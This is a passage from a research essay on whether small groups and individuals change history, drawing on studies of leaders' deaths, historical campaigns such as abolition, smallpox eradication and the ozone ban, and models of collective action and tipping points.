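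Real researchers crowd into promising areas rather than choosing at random, so how replaceable they are depends partly on how much attention their field gets. A discovery that a hundred laboratories are pursuing will probably come soon even if one of them drops out, but there is much less reason to expect a replacement in a field with five people in it. Ngo's best examples of replaceability, such as search engines and social networks, come from crowded fields.

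Simultaneous discovery is also weak evidence about how people will use an invention. By the early 1990s, several groups had built systems for finding and reading documents over the internet. In 1993 the University of Minnesota announced that it would charge some users of its system, Gopher. The same year CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the World Wide Web, gave up its rights to the web's basic software so that anyone could use it. Somebody else would probably have built something like the web, but it might not have been free. Even if others would have made the same invention, a group can have a large impact by deciding who may use it and on what terms.

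### What happens when leaders die

Historians have long disagreed about how much individual leaders matter. Leo Tolstoy thought that so-called great men merely gave names to events they didn't control, while Thomas Carlyle thought that a few such men largely determined the course of history. It is hard to settle the matter by comparing a country before and after a change of leader, because a bad economy often causes the change.

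*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders whose departure had nothing to do with the economy. From data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries since 1945, it picked out 57 who had died in office from natural causes or accidents. It then compared each country's economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after.

Growth changed more around these deaths than at other times in the same countries, with a variance 31% higher than expected if leaders made no difference. The average change was almost zero because growth rose after some deaths and fell after others. In Mozambique, for example, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about 84% of leaders, adds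 roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Over ten years, that would make a country about 16% richer.

The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points. It was especially strong where autocrats had no political parties or legislature to restrain them. Jones and Olken detected no effect on growth in democracies.

This method measures replaceability directly, because it compares leaders with the people who replaced them. If an excellent leader dies and an equally good one takes over, growth won't change. The results are evidence against the view that impersonal forces determine everything, but they concern people who controlled a state. A small campaign group has far less power than a president, and in a democracy it faces many of the same constraints.

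Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, accepted that leaders matter in general but asked whether anyone can tell which ones do. They estimated the contributions to economic growth of about 650 leaders who had spent at least three years in office. Only about 45 (7%) had an effect that was statistically distinguishable from zero. Growth varies so much from year to year for other reasons that most leaders aren't in office long enough for their own effect to be detected. When a leader stays for decades, the leader's effect becomes hard to separate from the country's.

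Easterly and Pennings tested ways of estimating a leader's contribution to economic growth, using simulations in which they knew the true contribution. Average growth during the leader's time in office, the obvious measure, had a typical error of 3.2 percentage points. Ignoring the growth figures and assuming that all leaders were equally good gave an error of only 1.5 points, and their own method reduced this only to 1.3. In these simulations, a leader whose country grew three points faster than expected had probably contributed only about half a point. Ngo suggested that leaders such as Deng Xiaoping and Lee Kuan Yew might deserve credit for the fall in Asian poverty. They may, but fast growth while they were in office is weak evidence for it.

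Fame was not a reliable guide either. The leader with the largest clear positive effect was Seretse Khama of Botswana, whom many people already admired. The most clearly harmful was Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general whose overthrow of Haiti's elected president brought on crippling sanctions. The quality of autocrats varied more than that of democratic leaders, but growth in their countries was also more erratic, so autocrats were no more likely to be among the clear cases.

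These findings are compatible with those of Jones and Olken. Researchers can have good evidence that some individuals change large outcomes without being able to tell which individuals did so. The same is probably true of small groups, which usually leave much less data than a national economy does.

### What happens when star scientists die

Most small groups are more like scientists than presidents, because they influence others mainly through ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

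After a star's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everybody else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the increase among outsiders more than made up for the loss. Total output rose by about 5%, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

The stars were therefore replaceable if we only count papers, but the newcomers took the subfields in a different direction. They drew on different research, and the growth came mostly from papers that did not build on the star's work. It was also concentrated among the most influential papers, with the number of outsiders' papers in the top 1% by citations rising by about 38%. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept rivals out by controlling funding or journals. Outsiders seem to have been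 reluctant to challenge a leading figure, so stars influenced their subfields partly by deterring other people's work.

An earlier study shows how easily a narrower comparison can mislead. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010) tracked the coauthors of 112 star scientists who died unexpectedly. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The study covered 8,220 coauthors, according to UC San Diego, and the decline was steepest among those whose research overlapped most with the star's. Someone who looked only at these coauthors would conclude that the stars were irreplaceable. Similarly, a funder who asks only a group's partners and grantees how much it matters will miss the people who would have entered the field if the group had not existed.

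Studies of scientists' deaths can't measure their full impact. The scientists in the larger study died at an average age of 61, and their published work remained available. The comparison measures the effect of losing them late in their careers, so it can't show whether their subfields would have existed if they had never become scientists. A group may have been essential to founding a field even if others could replace it now. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with a very different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or particle physics, where they are huge.

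### How small groups get too much credit

People often hear about small groups because the groups succeeded, which makes success look more common than it is. Suppose 1,024 groups each campaign on a different issue in five successive parliaments. None of them has any influence, and each issue has an even chance of going the group's way each time. By luck alone, about 32 groups will win all five times. Historians who study only those 32 will find experienced leaders, clever tactics and a record that looks remarkable. Researchers can avoid this error, called survivorship bias, by choosing cases before knowing how they turned out, or in a way that ignores the result, as Baumgartner and colleagues did when they asked lobbyists about their most recent issue.

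Hindsight causes a different mistake. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. They judged that ending to have been more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Knowing that a group won can make us overrate its importance, because we see a sound plan in the steps that led to victory and overlook the luck, or underrate it, because the victory seems inevitable. Predictions from the time help us check for both errors. If opponents and neutral observers expected the chemical ban to fail in 2029, the campaigners are less likely to have been riding a trend.

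Finally, several groups may each claim full credit for the same result. Suppose three groups campaigned for the ban, and it would have failed if any one of them had not taken part. Each can truthfully say that 50,000 people would have died without it, but the three claims add up to 150,000 lives when the ban saved only 50,000. If instead any one of the groups could have won alone, each has zero impact, because the other two would have succeeded without it, even though the three together saved 50,000 lives.

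Each of these figures correctly describes what would have happened if one group alone had been absent, but adding them together is a mistake. A funder who supported all three necessary groups and added up the lives saved in their annual reports would count every life three times. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge a related problem in their own work. Their model has no role for finance ministers or central bankers, so it may credit a president with what those officials did.

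In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a joint result by considering every order in which the groups could join, one at a time, and giving each group the average of what it adds when it joins. Suppose the ban needed a group of lawyers and at least one of two groups with large memberships. The lawyers complete the winning combination in four of the six possible orders and each membership group does so in one, so the lawyers get credit for about 33,300 lives and the other groups for about 8,300 each. These shares add up to the total, which makes them useful for dividing credit after the event. A group deciding whether to act should still ask what would change if it did nothing, given what it expects the others to do.

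### Questions to ask about any case

These questions can be applied to a nineteenth-century reform movement as well as to a research group that works on AI:

1. What was the trend before the group began, and did it change afterwards?
2. Who else was working towards the same result, and how close were they?
3. What happened in similar places that the group didn't reach, and did those places copy the ones it did?
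4. Did the group ride, hasten, strengthen or create the change? If it hastened the change, by how many years, and was there a deadline?
5. Has the change lasted, and would it survive if the group disappeared?
6. How many similar groups tried and failed?
7. Which other groups claim the same result, and would it still have happened without each of them?

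## Which small groups started or strengthened a trend?

Five campaigns plausibly started or strengthened a trend: the British committee against the slave trade, the World Health Organization's smallpox programme, the research that led to a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, the institutes that promoted free markets, and the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. All five are famous because the result they worked for came about, so we can use them to judge whether small groups ever matter, but not how often.

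### The abolition committee of 1787

In May 1787, twelve men met in a London printing shop and formed a committee to end Britain's slave trade. Nine of them were Quakers, members of a Protestant movement that rejects violence. The most active member was Thomas Clarkson, who was in his twenties and gave up a career in the church for the campaign. William Wilberforce argued the committee's case in Parliament.

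Many people had disliked slavery long before 1787, but very few had tried to end it. *Moral Capital*, by the historian Christopher Leslie Brown (2006), links the shift from dislike to action to new British anxieties about empire and nation. During the American Revolution, British writers called the rebels hypocrites for demanding liberty while owning slaves, and Americans replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Brown told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that neither side was proposing to free anyone. But their quarrel led people to see slavery as something particular people were to blame for, rather than as a fact of life, so opposing it became a sign of virtue. Some people acted on this before 1787. London Quakers petitioned Parliament against the trade in 1783, and James Ramsay, a clergyman who had lived in the Caribbean, published an influential attack on slavery there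 in 1784.

The committee made the slave trade a national issue. Clarkson toured the slaving ports to collect testimony from sailors. The campaigners distributed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, and Josiah Wedgwood's pottery firm designed a seal showing a kneeling slave. Parliament received about a hundred petitions in 1788 and 519 in 1792, with roughly 390,000 signatures. The House of Commons then voted to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled. War with France made reform look dangerous, and the committee stopped meeting for several years. Its chance came in 1806, when the prime minister died and several long-standing supporters of abolition joined the new government. They had not come to power because of slavery, and their government lasted only about a year, but Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

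Economic decline alone is a poor explanation for Britain's ban on the slave trade. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up the trade, and later slavery itself, because they no longer served its economy. According to The New York Review of Books, Seymour Drescher attacked this view in 1977 with overseas trade statistics, the kind of evidence Williams had used. Drescher denied that the British slave system had lost value before 1807. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, adds that the abolition movement began when the slave trade was at its height. He also told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who had given up slavery because it stopped being profitable. Some colonies, such as Barbados, were becoming less profitable, though, and Brown thinks historians should look again at how slavery and the Industrial Revolution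 were connected.

This doesn't show the committee was essential. Brown doubts that anyone could have taken slavery off the political agenda after the American Revolution, and he thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six. He considers the emergence of any movement the most unlikely part. Once each generation of politicians had to argue about slavery, campaigners could keep trying until a favourable government came along.

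Brown also argues that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force, and that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. The claim about other countries is too strong, because several northern American states began to abolish slavery between 1777 and 1804, France abolished it in its colonies in 1794 before Napoleon restored it, and the people of Haiti freed themselves by revolt. Britain still had a very large influence after 1815, when it used diplomatic and naval pressure to make Portugal, France and the Netherlands end their slave trades.

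The committee created Britain's first national campaign against the slave trade and probably hastened the ban, though nobody can say by how long. British ships carried more than 30,000 captives a year in the 1790s, so a ten-year delay could have meant another 300,000 captives, minus those whom other countries' traders would have taken anyway.

### The smallpox programme

By 1967 smallpox had disappeared from Europe and North America, but it still infected 10–15 million people a year elsewhere and killed about two million of them. That January the World Health Organization began an intensified programme to eradicate it. The American doctor Donald Henderson ran the programme from Geneva with a headquarters staff of about ten. Member governments had approved its initial budget of $2.4 million a year by only two votes.

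In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the WHO's members that they eradicate smallpox worldwide, and they adopted the goal the next year. The Soviet Union donated large amounts of vaccine, and scientists had already developed a freeze-dried version that survived tropical heat. But the WHO gave the effort little money for seven years because it was concentrating on malaria. A few countries, including China, eliminated the disease in that time, but it remained common in South Asia and much of Africa.

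Henderson's unit began by making the vaccine more reliable, sending batches to laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands for testing. It also adopted a forked needle that needed only about a quarter as much vaccine per person. The larger change was in strategy. Earlier campaigns had tried to vaccinate at least 80% of a population, which in a country the size of India would leave about 100 million people unprotected. In Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege didn't have enough vaccine for this, so his team searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them, and the outbreak stopped. The programme made this method central, and in the 1970s India sent more than 100,000 health workers from house to house looking for cases. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. According to its official history, *Smallpox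 and its Eradication* (1988), the programme cost about $300 million, two-thirds of which came from the affected countries.

Ngo counted the eradication of smallpox as an achievement of governments, and governments did provide nearly all of the workers and most of the money. Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. It infected only humans, caused a rash that anyone could recognise, and could be prevented for years with one vaccination. The WHO's malaria campaign had far more money and failed, so the choice of disease may have mattered more than the people in charge. Wealthy countries also had a selfish reason to eradicate smallpox, since they could then stop vaccinating their own citizens.

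Somebody would therefore probably have tried again if Henderson's programme had never begun, but waiting could have made eradication much harder. The vaccine contains a live virus that can kill people with weak immune systems, and HIV was spreading in central and eastern Africa by the early 1980s. A campaign that started in 1980 instead of 1967 would have had to vaccinate people during that epidemic. The unit certainly hastened eradication, and without it eradication might never have happened.

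### Rowland, Molina and the ozone layer

In late 1973 Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and Mario Molina, who had recently finished his doctorate, asked what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. Their only funding was a research grant that Rowland already held from the US Atomic Energy Commission, and they had no campaign organisation.

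CFCs are so stable that nothing near the ground breaks them down. Rowland and Molina calculated that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. The ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

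Other scientists were close behind. James Lovelock had found CFCs throughout the air over the Atlantic, and Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone, although they first considered chlorine from rockets and volcanoes. Somebody would probably have connected the two findings within a few years. Public opinion had also changed. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who chose pollution as a problem deserving more government attention rose from 17% to 53%, according to Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He found that environmentalism grew mostly from the grassroots rather than from a strategy set by a few funders.

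Rowland and Molina published their calculation in June 1974. They also called publicly for a ban, which was unusual for scientists at the time. An environmental law group petitioned the US government that November, the National Academy of Sciences largely supported the theory in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. World production fell, then recovered as other uses grew. In 1985, governments signed a treaty that committed them to cooperate but not to cut production. Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out.

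Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators set the Antarctic loss aside because nobody had yet proved what caused it. They relied instead on the theory from 1974 and ten years of work to test it. His account weakens the rival explanation that the Antarctic discovery would have produced a treaty anyway. DuPont, the largest producer, stood to profit from selling substitutes, but its interest in a treaty was partly a result of the pressure for one. It had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely again.

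A NASA team led by Paul Newman estimated in 2009 that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065 if CFC production had kept growing without regulation. This shows how much the treaty mattered, but not how much depended on Rowland and Molina, because other people would have discovered the danger within those ninety years. The two chemists hastened the discovery by perhaps a few years, and their campaigning probably hastened the first bans by more. Those years mattered a lot because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades and each year of production added to the damage.

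### Free-market institutes and conservative lawyers

Antony Fisher, a British farmer, read a condensed version of Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* in 1945 and asked Hayek whether he should go into politics. Hayek advised him to influence intellectuals instead. After making money from chicken farming, Fisher founded the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) in 1955. Ralph Harris and Arthur Seldon ran it from the late 1950s with a small staff, publishing short, readable papers by economists on subjects such as exchange controls, housing and the money supply.

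The IEA belonged to an international network. According to Muehlhauser, 26 thinkers had met in 1938 to look for a path between socialism and nineteenth-century laissez-faire. Their project inspired Hayek to create the Mont Pèlerin Society in 1947, and he persuaded its members and funders to spend decades winning over academics and journalists rather than pursue quick political gains. Most Western governments, however, were then moving towards more public ownership and economic planning. In the 1970s, simultaneous high inflation and high unemployment discredited the established policies. This was the kind of crisis Friedman had in mind. Keith Joseph, who had read the IEA's work and knew its staff, helped bring its ideas to Margaret Thatcher, who became prime minister in 1979.

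Big companies and wealthy people stood to benefit from the same ideas and could pay to spread them, which Muehlhauser thinks may be the largest single cause of the ideas' success. The crisis also changed minds in parties that the IEA had never won over. Britain's Labour government set limits on the growth of the money supply in 1976, and left-wing governments in France, Australia and New Zealand all turned towards markets in the 1980s. This suggests that much of the shift would have happened without the IEA, although New Zealand's reformers had read some of the same economists. The IEA probably strengthened the trend in Britain by supplying worked-out policies and a politician who believed in them, but it is much less likely to have created the trend.

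The American conservative legal movement gives better evidence because its donors tried two strategies. Muehlhauser relies on the standard history, *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) by the political scientist Steven Teles. By the 1970s liberals dominated law schools, legal charities and the American Bar Association. Conservative donors responded by funding regional law firms that also took money from local businesses. These firms achieved little, partly because the businesses dropped their free-market principles whenever regulation helped them. In a 1980 report, Michael Horowitz told the donors that nearly everything they were funding was badly designed. He advised them to organise by issue, depend less on business, compete in universities and accept that results would take decades.

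Many foundations changed course and backed the Federalist Society, which conservative law students had started in the early 1980s to hold debates and build a network. They also supported new law firms, two of which won important cases at the Supreme Court. The first firms had been far less successful, despite receiving millions of dollars. Because the donors and their aims were the same, comparing the two groups of firms is more informative than looking at the new firms alone. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the strategy, because by the 1990s Presidents Reagan and Bush had also appointed sympathetic judges to many courts.

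The law professor Henry Manne had already succeeded with a different method, running courses that taught economics to judges and law professors. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended one. He also helped arrange scholarships for economists to study law, and 16 of the first 33 recipients became academics. Between 1985 and 1989 conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to the field, known as law and economics, and programmes opened at most of the leading law schools. Attendance doesn't show whether the courses changed judges' decisions, but the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu later compared decisions from before and after the courses. Judges who had attended used more economic language and ruled against regulators more often. Manne's work therefore seems to have had an impact, and he wasn't easy to replace because few other people were teaching judges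 economics. The wider movement strengthened a conservative turn in the courts that Republican presidents would have attempted anyway.

### Pugwash and nuclear arms control

In July 1957, twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. Cyrus Eaton, a wealthy industrialist with a house there, paid for the meeting. The physicist Joseph Rotblat organised the conferences that followed, usually with very little money. The American group estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, but in most years it managed on about half that. Larger sums came after the Cold War. The MacArthur Foundation's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* lists nine grants from 1991 to 2005, totalling $2.875 million.

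Governments were already discussing limits on nuclear tests by 1957, and fallout from those tests was alarming the public. Pugwash added a channel of communication that *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes as rare at the time. Its members had no authority to negotiate, so they could discuss ideas that their governments had not approved and then take those ideas home to officials.

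The clearest example concerns missile defence. If one side can shoot down incoming missiles, the other has a reason to build more, so a defensive weapon can speed up an arms race. American scientists presented this argument at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964. Soviet leaders didn't accept it at first, and in 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin told President Johnson that defending one's own people was plainly moral. But Soviet scientists who had heard the argument at Pugwash and in a smaller study group repeated it in Moscow. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each only two defensive sites.

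Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* makes the fullest case that such contacts changed Soviet policy, disputing the view of many observers that their influence was negligible. A *Physics Today* review of the book called the argument powerful and noted that officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. In a September 1972 memo, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a Soviet participant, credited Pugwash proposals with six treaties, including the one on missile defence and a ban on biological weapons. The memo is useful evidence from the time, but he was defending fifteen years of his own movement's work to the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

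Both governments had other reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and in 1969 the US Senate came within one vote of stopping the American system. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union through the treaty. Pugwash could at most have supplied the argument about stability. For the 1963 test ban, its scientists proposed sealed automatic instruments to detect underground explosions, and Khrushchev took up the idea. But the final treaty left underground tests legal, so it didn't need the instruments.

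We may never know how much influence Pugwash had. Kraft and colleagues note that many of the relevant documents remain secret, and Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that the conferences were private and the organisation complicated. Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev both acknowledged its work, but this is weak evidence because politicians lose nothing by praising scientists. Pugwash probably strengthened Soviet support for limits on missile defence, and may have hastened the treaty. This is the least certain of the five cases, and its result was less durable than the others because the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

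### Groups that achieved little

These five cases would be misleading without failures for comparison. Muehlhauser examined two fields that stayed tiny for decades despite devoted supporters. Cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them, began in the 1960s, and companies had frozen only about 250 people when he wrote. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's 1980s proposal for tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. When the US government expanded its nanotechnology funding in 2003, the money went to more conventional chemistry and materials science, and officials largely excluded Drexler.

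Advocates in both fields sought publicity before much technical work had been done, and they were dismissive of the established scientists whose help they needed. Those scientists fought back. According to a history by a supporter of cryonics, specialists in low-temperature biology changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only company that made suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser is very unsure whether these quarrels made much difference. The simplest explanation is that most scientists doubted that frozen people could be revived or that the machines would work, and would have had the same doubts if the advocates had been polite.

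Some political and moral movements grew much larger before they faded. *5 Historical Case Studies for an EA in Decline* (2025), whose author claims no expertise in history, describes several that spread among educated people. The Technocracy movement wanted engineers to run North America and replace prices with energy certificates. It attracted wide attention in the Depression, but its leader gave a disastrous speech in 1933, its members split into factions, and Roosevelt's New Deal offered a less drastic remedy. Moral Re-Armament recruited at elite universities and met kings and queens, but its programme was so vague that it is hard to tell what it wanted people to do. The author looked for movements that had suffered a scandal, so these examples probably overstate how often scandals cause decline.

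A movement can also fail while some of its ideas survive. The Saint-Simonians were French utopians of the 1820s and 1830s. Former members went on to found a major investment bank, build railways and negotiate France's 1860 free-trade treaty with Britain, so *5 Historical Case Studies for an EA in Decline* is too harsh when it says the movement left little lasting trace. Similarly, the founders of Alcoholics Anonymous took much of their method from the movement that became Moral Re-Armament.

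### What the successes share

Persistence, publicity, access to powerful people and a timely crisis do not separate the successes from the failures, because some of the failed groups had them too. The five successful campaigns took between 13 and 24 years to reach their main result, but cryonicists have persisted for sixty years. Cryonics, nanotechnology and Technocracy all received plenty of publicity, and Moral Re-Armament had access to powerful people. Technocracy also had a crisis to exploit, since the Depression had made many people doubt capitalism, but a rival programme suited the circumstances better.

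A clearer difference lies in what each group asked others to do.

| Group | What it asked for | Could anyone have done it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition committee | A law against the British slave trade | Yes |
| Smallpox unit | A search for cases and vaccination around them | Yes |
| Rowland and Molina | A ban on CFC sprays | Yes |
| IEA | The removal of particular economic controls | Yes |
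| Pugwash | Limits on missile defences | Yes |
| Cryonics | Support for a revival that nobody could perform | No |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Support for machines that nobody could build | No |
| Technocracy | A new economic system for a continent | Probably not |
| Moral Re-Armament | Moral improvement in people and nations | Too vague to say |

The successful groups also relied on someone with the authority to act, whether Parliament, a health ministry or a head of government. The groups were not powerful themselves, and in each case events outside their control helped make that authority willing to act.

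In his most thorough study, Muehlhauser found that bioethicists, who study moral questions in medicine, also benefited from having little competition. American doctors had largely stopped issuing authoritative guidance on such questions, so when scandals and new treatments made these questions urgent in the 1960s and 1970s, a small number of philosophers and theologians became the recognised experts. He estimates that funders spent only $10–20 million on the field in that period. In 1972 none of the American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% required one. British and Dutch doctors faced the same new treatments but had kept their authority, and bioethicists there had much less influence. Manne also had little competition, as hardly anyone was applying economics to law. This fits the evidence from simultaneous discovery that people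 are harder to replace in fields few others have entered.

Nine groups are far too few to prove any of this. Anyone who looks for a shared feature after learning the results will probably find one. If half of all groups have some feature, there is only a 3% chance that five successful groups will all have it by luck. But someone who checks twenty such features, all unrelated, has a 47% chance of finding at least one that all five share. It is also easier to judge a request practical once somebody has carried it out. In 1787 many people would have said that Parliament could never abolish such a profitable trade.

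A group also needs more than a practical request to succeed. Nearly every side in Baumgartner and colleagues' lobbying study wanted something the government could have done, and most of the campaigns for change still failed. Nobody has counted the small committees that achieved nothing, so a group can get some idea from these cases of what to avoid, such as asking for something nobody can do, but can't use them to estimate its chance of success.

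The comparisons within a single case deserve more trust. The WHO had the same goal before and after 1967, the conservative donors paid for two kinds of law firm, and American and European doctors faced the same ethical questions. In each comparison much stayed the same but the result differed, which is some evidence that people's choices made a difference. Most of those choices sped up or strengthened something that others also wanted. None of the five groups clearly created a large and lasting change that would never have happened without it. The cases are therefore consistent with Ngo's view that such groups are rare, but they are evidence against the idea that small groups merely follow trends.

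## How can a few people move something large?

The abolition committee had twelve members and Henderson's smallpox office had about ten staff, yet each got thousands of other people to act. Social scientists have several explanations of how a few people can do this. Some require only one person and a crowd ready to follow, while others require a quarter of the population.

### Why small groups organise more easily

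In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson challenged the assumption that people with a common interest will work together to promote it. A tariff on imported wheat raises the income of every wheat farmer, including those who did nothing to get it, so each farmer would prefer to leave the campaigning to others. Olson's dictionary entry summarising the theory, *collective action* (2008), explains that each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. In a group of ten identical members, each receives a tenth of what their own effort achieves, compared with a millionth in a group of a million.

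If a group's members share a benefit equally, a self-interested member will pay the full cost of getting it when their own share is worth more than that cost. Suppose a tax break is worth $1 million to an industry and lobbying for it costs $50,000. In an industry of ten firms, each would receive $100,000, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. With a hundred firms, each would receive $10,000, so none would pay for it alone.

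Members of a small group can also bargain with each other, because everyone notices when somebody stops contributing. Larger groups usually need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. For example, a union may make membership a condition of employment, and a medical association may give its members professional publications. Most consumers and taxpayers have no such incentives, and Olson observes that they rarely belong to organisations that work mainly for their common interest. This helps explain how a few companies can get a law passed that costs millions of customers a little money each.

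Small groups don't always have the advantage. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) show that larger groups are more effective if the burden of lobbying rises steeply enough with effort. For example, if the burden equals the square of the hours a person puts in, one person who works a hundred hours bears a burden of 10,000, while a hundred people who work an hour each bear a total of 100.

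Olson's theory also describes companies better than reformers. The abolitionists in London gained nothing personally from ending the slave trade, so self-interest can't explain why they acted, although it may explain why so few others did. A person who cares about everybody's benefit will compare the cost with B rather than B / N, and so may act no matter how many people share the benefit. The theory also explains only how a group forms, not how it gets other people to change.

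### One person and a crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices that depend on how many other people have already made them, such as joining a strike or a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before they will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others are rioting.

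Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting. He then replaced the person with threshold 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. A newspaper would report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

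The process follows a simple equation. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(r) is the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than r, then:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the original crowd this happens only when everyone has joined, but in the altered crowd it happens after one person has joined.

Granovetter's example makes collective behaviour look almost impossible to predict, because people follow their thresholds exactly and a tiny difference can decide whether a cascade happens. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people sometimes join too early, hold back or drop out. In one version, people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, and most of the unpredictability disappeared, because somebody would eventually join early and keep the cascade going. Random behaviour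 could also start a cascade in a crowd where nobody had a threshold of 0. Macy and Evtushenko suggest this may help explain surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

The readier a crowd is to act, the less it needs any particular person to start a cascade, and the less credit that person deserves. Suppose a hundred people are each waiting for one other person to act, and each has a 1% chance of acting anyway on any given day. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them will act that day. An activist who goes first this morning will appear to have caused the whole uprising, but will probably have brought it forward by only a day or two.

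### Committed minorities

An established custom is harder to change, because anyone who switches alone will be out of step with everyone else. Researchers have therefore asked how large a minority must be to overturn a custom if its members never give up.

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, simulated a population in which each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. A committed minority always holds A, and everyone else starts with B. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices one of their opinions to a listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people drop the other one. If not, the listener adds it.

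The result depends on whether the minority exceeds a threshold of about 10% of the population. Just below the threshold, about 65% of the population still hold only B after the simulation settles, while just above it everyone soon adopts A. In a finite population the minority always wins eventually, but below the threshold the time required grows exponentially with population size. If a hundred extra people doubled the time, a thousand extra people would multiply it by 1,024. Above the threshold the time grows only logarithmically, so going from a thousand people to a million would roughly double it.

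Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) found a higher figure in an experiment with real people, reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

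In five groups the confederates made up at most 21% of the total, and all five attempts failed. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name. In the remaining five groups the confederates made up 25–31%, and between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. In one comparison, the group that succeeded had just one more confederate than the group that failed.

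Centola and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a universal figure. Their model assumes that people choose the name that would have worked best in their recent encounters, and the participants behaved as if they remembered the last twelve or so. With longer memories, the minority would need to be larger. Ten groups is also a small sample, and participants had no reason to prefer a name except that others were using it. People may defend a religious practice or a property right much more stubbornly.

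Other simulations have produced figures from almost zero to 40%. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the threshold varies between 10% and 40% if some members of the minority are more committed than others. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) gives two further reasons why the figures differ. The first is how readily people abandon their old habit. In Xie and colleagues' simulation, people who agree on one opinion always drop the other. Iacopini and colleagues let them keep both some of the time, and simulated the result on a record of who had met whom among 327 people at a French high school. A single committed person usually converted the whole school when people dropped the alternative about a third of the time, but made no progress when they always dropped it.

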